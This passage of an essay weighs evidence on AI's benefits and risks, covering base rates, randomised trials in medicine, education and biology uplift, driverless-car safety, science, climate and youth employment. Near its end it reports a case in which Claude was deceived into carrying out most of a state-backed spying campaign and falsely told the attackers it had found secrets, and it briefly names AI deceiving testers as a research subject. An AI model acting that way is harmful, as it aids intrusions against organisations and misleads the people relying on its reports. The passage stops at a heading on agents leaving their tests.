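A single comparison can give very different estimates of the risk from AI, depending on how broadly it is drawn. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached their part of the world. If AI is like the arrival of humans, that suggests a 50% risk. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven are not known to have wiped out anything, so the average risk from a great ape is about 6%. Averaged over some 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. People who fear AI expect it to be like humans, while those who don't fear it expect something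 more like a gorilla, so choosing a comparison already involves most of the disagreement it was supposed to settle.

The comparison with earlier inventions is the one optimists have in mind, and its arithmetic is less comforting than they might expect. Nobody can get a base rate by counting extinctions, because there have been none. One standard rule says that if something has never happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

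1 / (2*n* + 2)

Freitas-Groff counts about ten kinds of invention that an observer could reasonably have feared would end humanity. Since none did, he estimates a 4.5% chance that the next one will. Counting individual inventions instead gives about ninety and lowers the estimate to about 0.5%. He thinks both figures are too high because they ignore everything else we know, such as how long humans have survived. But ten safe kinds of invention are weak evidence of safety. Even if each had carried a 37% chance of killing everyone, there would have been a 1% chance of surviving all ten.

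He also estimates what share of the resources people now control would pass to AI, and these averages are much higher, at 16–26%. New species and large organisations have taken over a great deal without exterminating their predecessors. On this evidence, the gradual loss of control that Kulveit's group describes is more likely than extinction.

Freitas-Groff wants people to treat these numbers as a starting point. Suppose some piece of evidence, such as AI systems deceiving their testers, is five times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't. That evidence should raise a starting estimate of 4% to 17%, but one of 0.03% to only 0.15%. Base rates don't justify either certainty of doom or dismissal of the danger.

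### Nobody records the end of the world

If people on a thousand planets invented something that wiped out nine civilisations in ten, a hundred civilisations would survive. An optimist on any of the surviving planets could truthfully say that no invention had ever destroyed humanity.

Philosophers disagree about how far humanity's survival shows that its technology is safe. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors tend to underestimate the kinds of disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Teruji Thomas replied in 2024 that survival is still evidence of safety. Suppose an invention is harmless on a thousand planets, but on another thousand it destroys 900 of the civilisations. Of the 1,100 surviving civilisations, 1,000 had the harmless version, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should be 91% confident that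 her invention was safe. If she doesn't count her own survival as evidence, she stays at 50%. Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it supports confidence in inventions people have already survived, and gives much less reason for confidence in a new kind.

Smaller disasters do leave witnesses, as when the ocean-going ships that Yglesias mentioned brought diseases and conquerors to the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the population there had died by the early 1600s. Another people's technology destroyed many of those societies, even though the ocean-going ship looks like a success in the history of humanity as a whole.

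People have also avoided some disasters by luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively as chlorine. Companies didn't know this when they chose to develop CFCs, which contain chlorine. If they had developed bromine compounds instead, he said, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

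## Controlled trials of AI as a remedy and as a danger

Researchers can test some of AI's effects with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI. If the groups are large, a clear difference between them probably comes from the AI and not from the kind of people who choose to use it. Such trials are the best way to estimate *s*, the share of existing harm that AI removes, and they can test parts of *A*, the harm it adds.

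A trial can measure a final outcome, which people want for its own sake, such as survival or recovery, or an intermediate outcome, which is a step on the way, such as a correct diagnosis. The difference matters because a treatment can improve an intermediate outcome without improving the final one. In the late 1980s, many cardiologists were giving heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in an American trial of two such drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took one died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

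### Breast screening in Sweden

In 2021 and 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. The Swedish government, the Swedish Cancer Society and a confederation of cancer centres paid for the trial.

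*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of controlled trials of AI, reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers is an intermediate outcome, because it helps a woman only if earlier treatment benefits her, and some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused her problems.

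The trial's main endpoint, interval cancers, was closer to what patients care about. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 of them per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and it narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but luck could explain the difference.

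These rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding the other 64 or so might have let women start treatment a year or two earlier than if the cancers had been found at the next screening, or it might have led to unnecessary treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. MASAI's results don't show which happened, and Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

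The evidence that AI saves labour is stronger. A country with too few radiologists might be able to screen nearly twice as many women with the same staff, if it could also afford the machines and the treatment.

In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when AI software highlighted growths on the screen and in 40.4% without it. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial didn't measure how many patients later got cancer.

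### A second opinion in Nairobi

AI might do more good where doctors are scarce. In poorer countries, 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented are among people who had already reached a health service, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Better advice for the staff who treat them could therefore save many lives without new drugs.

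Researchers have tested AI twice at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. A program called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. Red means it has found a serious problem, and the officer must look at the warning but doesn't have to follow it.

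*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the program, which was randomly assigned to half the officers in each clinic. Doctors graded the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and chose the doctors who graded the notes.

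The graders read the officers' notes but did not see the patients. A program that tells officers what they forgot to write down will make their notes look better even if the care stays the same, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care.

As with tuberculosis, having the remedy was easier than getting people to use it. In the first month, officers who could see the program's red warnings left problems uncorrected almost as often as officers who couldn't. The gap widened only after Penda coached them, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the program, and told officers how they compared with their peers.

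The second trial, by Agweyu and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included coming back still ill, needing emergency care, and dying. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits to develop the program but had no role in the trial.

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, which is easy to misread because the AI group had more failures. Adjustment can reverse a comparison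 when patients in the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others, and if its patients were sicker than average, the raw figures make the AI look worse than it was. Adjusting is therefore reasonable, but I would not put much confidence in a benefit that appears only after adjustment.

The trial was big enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a much smaller reduction. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told reporters that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The AI costs 4 cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, preventing a failure costs about $8. The AI would be good value even if it worked far less well, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

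Two weeks is also a short follow-up. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a prompt from the program led her to check his heart. She heard signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent him home, he might have seemed fine two weeks later, and a trial like this one would probably have missed the benefit of the diagnosis.

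### Good answers that people don't use

A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 of the program's red warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the warnings.

Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved American doctors' scores on written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

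That trial doesn't show that doctors should leave diagnosis to GPT-4, because it worked from case descriptions that doctors had already written, with the relevant facts in them. The results are much worse when members of the public describe the symptoms themselves. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports on a trial with ten medical scenarios, in which people who asked a chatbot made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenario. People who used the same chatbots named one in about a third of cases, partly because they left out important details and didn't recognise the right suggestion.

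A model's exam score is therefore a poor guide to how much *s* will rise when people use it. Newer models may ask better questions and elicit more information from users, but this needs to be tested with users.

### A drug designed by AI

The optimists hope most for new cures, and the drug rentosertib is an early test of that hope. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the disease.

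Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main endpoint was safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each drug group had an adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Lung capacity, measured as the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group.

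An improvement would be remarkable in a disease that normally only gets worse. But this comparison is between groups of 18 and 17 patients. A rough calculation from the published ranges gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a plausible range from about −10 to 250, so the true difference could be zero. The trial also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would show a good result by chance.

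Other drugs for the same disease have looked this promising and then failed. *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment* describes a 23-patient trial of ziritaxestat in which lung capacity rose by 25 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients who took the drug and fell by 70 millilitres in those who didn't. Its developers then ran two large trials and stopped both early. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that the drug didn't slow the disease and that more patients died on it than on the placebo. Another drug, pamrevlumab, reduced the loss of lung capacity by about 70% in a mid-sized trial but failed in a larger one.

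A trial as small as rentosertib's can reveal common side effects and show whether a bigger trial is worth running. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that the bigger trial had begun. It will enrol 320 patients, who will be treated for 52 weeks, so the result cannot come before the second half of 2027.

The company says its AI gets a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials in 12 to 18 months, instead of the usual two and a half to four years. If so, AI saves one to three years at the start, but that doesn't shorten the trials themselves. Amodei replies that very effective drugs need less testing, and he is right about the statistics. If rentosertib had cured nearly everyone who took it, 71 patients would have been more than enough to show that it worked.

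### Tutors and crutches

AI could help people out of poverty by improving education. In 2024 the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which secondary school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Martín De Simone and colleagues compared them with students who had not won places in the programme's lottery. The programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59% of it. The Bank's researchers put the overall gains at one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because students there usually learn little in a year.

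The students without places got no extra lessons. So the trial shows that the programme worked, but six weeks of extra afternoons with a teacher and no chatbot might have achieved some of the same gain. The World Bank was also evaluating its own programme.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and their practice scores were 48% higher than those of classes without one. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the chatbot, many of whom had asked it for the answers during practice, scored 17% lower than those who had never had it.

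Other classes used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help but did not reveal the answer. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and on the exam they did about as well as students without AI, so this version neither harmed their learning nor measurably improved it. If the trial had measured only practice scores, an intermediate outcome, both chatbots would have looked very successful.

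Experts may lose skills in the same way. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopists whose detection of adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% of patients to 22.4% after their hospitals began using AI routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, doctors' poorer performance without it offsets part of the benefit of using it.

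### Can a chatbot make a novice dangerous?

Researchers can't let amateurs release a virus, so trials of this danger have to measure an intermediate outcome. The best of them is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to have access to AI models or only to the internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the work needed to make a virus. The internet-only group provided the comparison with existing tools needed to assess marginal risk.

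Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This reassuring result undermines any claim that a chatbot of that period could turn a typical beginner into a virologist in a few weeks.

But there were only nine successes, so AI could have cut the chance of finishing by three quarters or nearly tripled it. The results on individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

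Hong and colleagues' range includes the doubling that Amodei reported from Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, but not the tripling. In one of Anthropic's own tests that year, people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. But they were writing plans, which are further from a weapon than laboratory work is. The gap between the two results resembles the gap between AI's results on medical exams and its results with patients.

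A 1.4-fold increase would still matter. If AI gave 1.4 times as many people the ability to make a pathogen, the annual chance of an attack in the earlier example would rise from 0.3% to 0.42%. The trial also measured ordinary volunteers working for one summer, while a terrorist group could choose its most talented members and give them years to work.

In both the Kenyan trial and the laboratory trial, the best estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference was not significant and the plausible range included no effect. Anyone who counts the Kenyan result as a probable benefit should therefore count the laboratory result as a probable danger. People tend to interpret results like these to suit themselves. An optimist may say that the Kenyan trial was too small to detect the real benefit but conclude from the laboratory trial that the danger is a myth, and a pessimist can make the same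 mistake in reverse.

### Winning arguments

AI has a much clearer effect on what people believe. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford published the preprint "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". Their AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence than opinions reported on a questionnaire because they show what people do.

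Hackenburg had earlier led experiments with some 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive about politics, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This is a danger for elections even without superintelligence.

There is evidence that AI's persuasiveness can be a remedy for false beliefs as well as a danger. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 talk to Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

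Participants in these experiments agree to the conversation, and researchers usually pay them for it, whereas most people hang up on canvassers. Political chatbots are therefore likely to have a smaller effect outside the laboratory, and a smaller one still if every party uses them.

AI may have done better at persuasion than at helping Nairobi's patients or novices in a laboratory because it does the persuading itself. A clinical officer can ignore its advice and a novice can misunderstand it, but a chatbot deals directly with the person it is persuading. The AI that read images in Sweden also did part of the work directly. This explanation is tentative, because it rests on a handful of trials that measured very different things. If it is right, AI agents that carry out whole tasks will bring both larger benefits and larger dangers than trials of AI as an adviser suggest.

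### Where trials stop

Even large trials can miss rare harms. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* cases, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. None of the 4,693 patients in the Kenyan AI group suffered serious harm that reviewers blamed on the program, so the rate is probably below 1 in 1,600. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so at a rate just under that limit, the program would seriously harm about 230 of them a year. The real number may well be zero, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference doesn't prove safety. Records of ordinary use can cover far more cases, as they do for driverless cars, but without the protection of random assignment.

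This kind of solution isn't available for extinction. Even if a hundred civilisations launched a superintelligence and all survived, the rule would still allow a risk of up to 3% for the next one, and we have only one civilisation and no control group. Trials can test parts of the extinction scenario, such as whether a model deceives its operators or whether safety training changes how it behaves when nobody seems to be watching, but estimating the probability of catastrophe from those results still depends on argument.

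Trials also can't measure AI's effects on a whole society, because they compare people within the same society, and anything AI does to everyone at once cancels out. In a trial, the job applicants mentioned earlier would do better with AI, but that advantage would disappear once they all had it. Researchers sometimes randomise whole villages, as they have with vaccines and cash payments, which would catch some of these effects. But the loss of control that Kulveit's group fears would unfold over decades and across whole economies, and researchers can't randomly assign countries to it.

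Then there is the age of the models. By the time a trial appears, the AI in it is usually out of date:

| Trial | AI system | People took part | Results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Sweden | Image-reading software | 2021–22 | January 2026 (interval cancers) |
| Mathematics in Turkey | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | July 2024 |
| English in Nigeria | Copilot, based on GPT-4 | Mid-2024 | May 2025 |
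| Treatment failures in Kenya | GPT-4o | April–July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Novices in a laboratory | Models of mid-2025 | June–August 2025 | February 2026 |

The delay weakens evidence that AI is safe more than evidence that it helps. If an old model helped patients, a newer one in the same role will probably help them at least as much. But a finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous becomes a poorer guide to current models with every release. The laboratory trial was reassuring about the models of mid-2025, and I know of no published trial of the same kind that tested the much stronger models of 2026.

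Trials can be faster than this. In 2020 British hospitals agreed on one simple method for testing COVID-19 treatments and took only about three months to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Governments could keep a similar trial open permanently for AI, with volunteers and laboratories ready to test each new model before its release. The testers would have to find a danger before somebody else did, and they would find only the kinds that the trial's designers had thought of.

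## What AI in use has done so far

Records of ordinary use can reveal harms that nobody designed an experiment to find. But without random assignment, somebody has to choose what to compare the users with, and the company that sells the AI often makes that choice.

### Driverless cars

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less common, with about 3 instead of an expected 58.

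Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. Then they raise the result, because the police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report all of its own. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

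Waymo's staff chose the method and published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own count of driverless car crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers took the crash reports that driverless car companies filed between 2021 and 2024, removed duplicates and non-crashes, and judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)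 gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both figures for that city could be right, because the IIHS researchers included crashes without injuries and used older data. A single percentage for the safety of driverless cars is hard to interpret without knowing which crashes it covers.

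Raw crash counts can overstate the danger of Waymo's cars because they include minor collisions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions federal records of 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months, but these records include any contact with a person, vehicle or object. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

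Some critics object to the average human driver as a baseline, because the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars without automatic braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answered this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this comparison Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Better equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

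Nobody has made an equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers. The right baseline also depends on which journey the robotaxi replaces. A Waymo ride prevents more harm if it replaces a drunk man's drive home than if it replaces a ride with a careful taxi driver. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxis across a range of crash types.

The record is also short for judging deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles of average driving would involve only about three. The cars have mostly stayed on the kind of road they handle well. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that they drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix problems around construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. A software fault could also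 affect thousands of cars on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that AI in use removes an existing harm. The total is small because Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and Waymo has driven only about 45 minutes' worth of that. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, around nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries, where Waymo doesn't operate. Its cars are also specialised AI, so their safety record is little evidence of whether a general superintelligence would be worth its risks.

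### More papers, fewer topics

The optimists' favourite example from science is AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Biologists need these shapes to understand how proteins work and how a drug might block them, and finding one in the laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, teams had to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published, and most of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, compared with about 200,000 that laboratories had worked out in the previous fifty years.

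A contest with hidden answers is a very good test because the company can't choose which results to show. But in 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's most confident predictions with new experimental data and found that about 10% contained serious errors that could mislead someone designing a drug. A protein's shape is also just an intermediate outcome, and any treatment it leads to must still go through trials as slow as rentosertib's.

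Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to find papers that applied AI among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years sooner.

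Ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely to take up AI. Hao and colleagues compared people who had similar positions early in their careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Most of the AI in their data also predates chatbots. Papers and citations are also intermediate outcomes, since tripling a field's papers doesn't necessarily triple its knowledge.

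They then measured how wide a range of subjects the research covered. Software placed each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and they calculated how widely a batch of papers spread out. AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than other papers and clustered around subjects with plenty of data. The scientists who built on them engaged with each other's work 22% less.

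A difference of 4.63% is modest, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science much yet. But the pattern matters for the optimists' forecast, because Amodei expects AI to speed up rare, fundamental discoveries, and these often come from subjects with little data and few researchers. A disease of the poor may have little data because nobody has paid to collect it. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth complains that funders treat AI as a way to speed up science without asking what slows it down. He quotes an analysis that compares this to widening a road when the delay is at the tollbooth.

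### Whose discovery is it?

In September and October 2026, AI companies claimed discoveries of the kind Amodei has in mind. Anthropic announced on 23 September that its model Claude had helped find a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model built on the group's findings and may have saved it some time. Measuring the model's contribution would require estimating when the scientists would have reached the same result by themselves, which neither side can know.

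Mathematics is a better test because a proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had used the same model's work in September to support a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

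A Lean proof makes it very hard to dispute that a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and judge whether the result is new or interesting. Readers also need to know how many problems the model failed to solve. But if even a fraction of these results hold up, they would be strong evidence that AI can do original work when each attempt can be checked quickly and reliably. That makes mathematics close to the best case for AI. Medicine is much further from it, because a test takes days in a cell culture and years in a clinical trial.

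### Electricity now, savings later

AI's harm to the climate has been measured, while its benefit to the climate is still a promise. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption, and that this would more than double by 2030. Generating the electricity used in 2024 released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI accounted for only part of the electricity use and emissions.

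In the same year the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in "Green and intelligent" that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They looked at three sectors:

| Sector | What AI might do | Possible annual saving by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Manage grids so that wind and solar farms supply more of the power | 1.8 billion tonnes |
| Meat and dairy | Help to develop substitutes that people would want to eat | 0.9–3.0 billion tonnes |
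| Cars | Make better batteries and encourage people to share vehicles | 0.5–0.6 billion tonnes |

If these savings arrived, 6% of the lower estimate would be enough to offset everything data centres emitted in 2024. But Stern's group expects data centres and AI to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035. At the top of that range, and with the lower estimate of savings, AI would have to deliver half of the projected savings to break even.

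The larger problem is that most of these savings depend on what people do. Over half of the upper estimate comes from food, and requires millions of people to eat less beef because AI has helped someone make a convincing substitute. Grid operators have to adopt the software, and governments have to let companies build the wind farms and power lines. AI could also increase emissions, for example by helping oil companies find more oil, or by making taxis so cheap that people travel further. Stern and colleagues show that the savings are possible, but they have yet to be achieved, while data centres are already using the electricity.

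### Are young people losing work to AI?

Andreessen argued that when machines take over people's work, those people will find new work. The best-known test of this uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

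They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The exception was people aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If their employment had grown as fast in the most exposed occupations as in the rest, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level there instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19%. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

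The gap grew mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. The falls came in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where they use it to help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what they learn from experience. Hao's group found something similar in science, where teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior members.

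The gap might have little to do with AI, but two other explanations for it have become less convincing. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and others blamed overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic. However, the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson's group leaves out technology firms.

Remote work is a more serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. New employees learn by watching their colleagues and asking questions, and managers find it harder to teach and supervise them from a distance, so a firm that moves online has less reason to hire beginners. The same occupations are exposed to both remote work and AI, with software developers near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million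 new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, remote work and AI each seemed to explain a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

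The timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the relative decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent effect of AI.

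Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson's group counted young people in jobs up to June 2026. Both groups may be partly right, since a firm that had already turned its junior jobs into written tasks for people at home would find those tasks easier to hand to an AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They describe the gap but don't claim to prove that AI caused it.

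Evidence from Canada is mixed too. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between 2022 and 2026, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace them. One would expect the opposite if AI were to blame. But the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble than others finding work, while the rate at which people lose or leave jobs has stayed about the same in both groups.

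The evidence so far does not contradict Andreessen's forecast, but it is a weak test because AI has not yet displaced many workers. Young people's employment has grown in occupations less exposed to AI, which may mean that some who would have become programmers are doing something else, as he would predict. However, the payroll data count jobs rather than follow people, so they can't show whether someone who didn't become a programmer found equally good work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms is about 2% lower than in 2022, while it has risen in every older group, so any new jobs for young people have not fully replaced those lost.

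If AI is responsible, the harm could also take years to appear in payroll records, because firms that don't train beginners now will have fewer experienced workers in 2035.

### A spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Claude also made things up, sometimes telling the attackers it had found secrets when it hadn't.

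Claude was pursuing the attackers' aims, after they had lied to it about what the work was for, so the case is evidence about misuse and has little bearing on whether AI systems will develop aims of their own. It also doesn't settle how much risk AI adds. State-backed hackers broke into organisations like these long before chatbots, and the 80–90% figure measures how much labour the AI saved them, not how many extra break-ins they managed. Saving labour probably leads to more attacks, since a group that needs fewer skilled people can choose more targets. But Anthropic had no comparison group, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little for them to check the account.

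### Agents that left their tests

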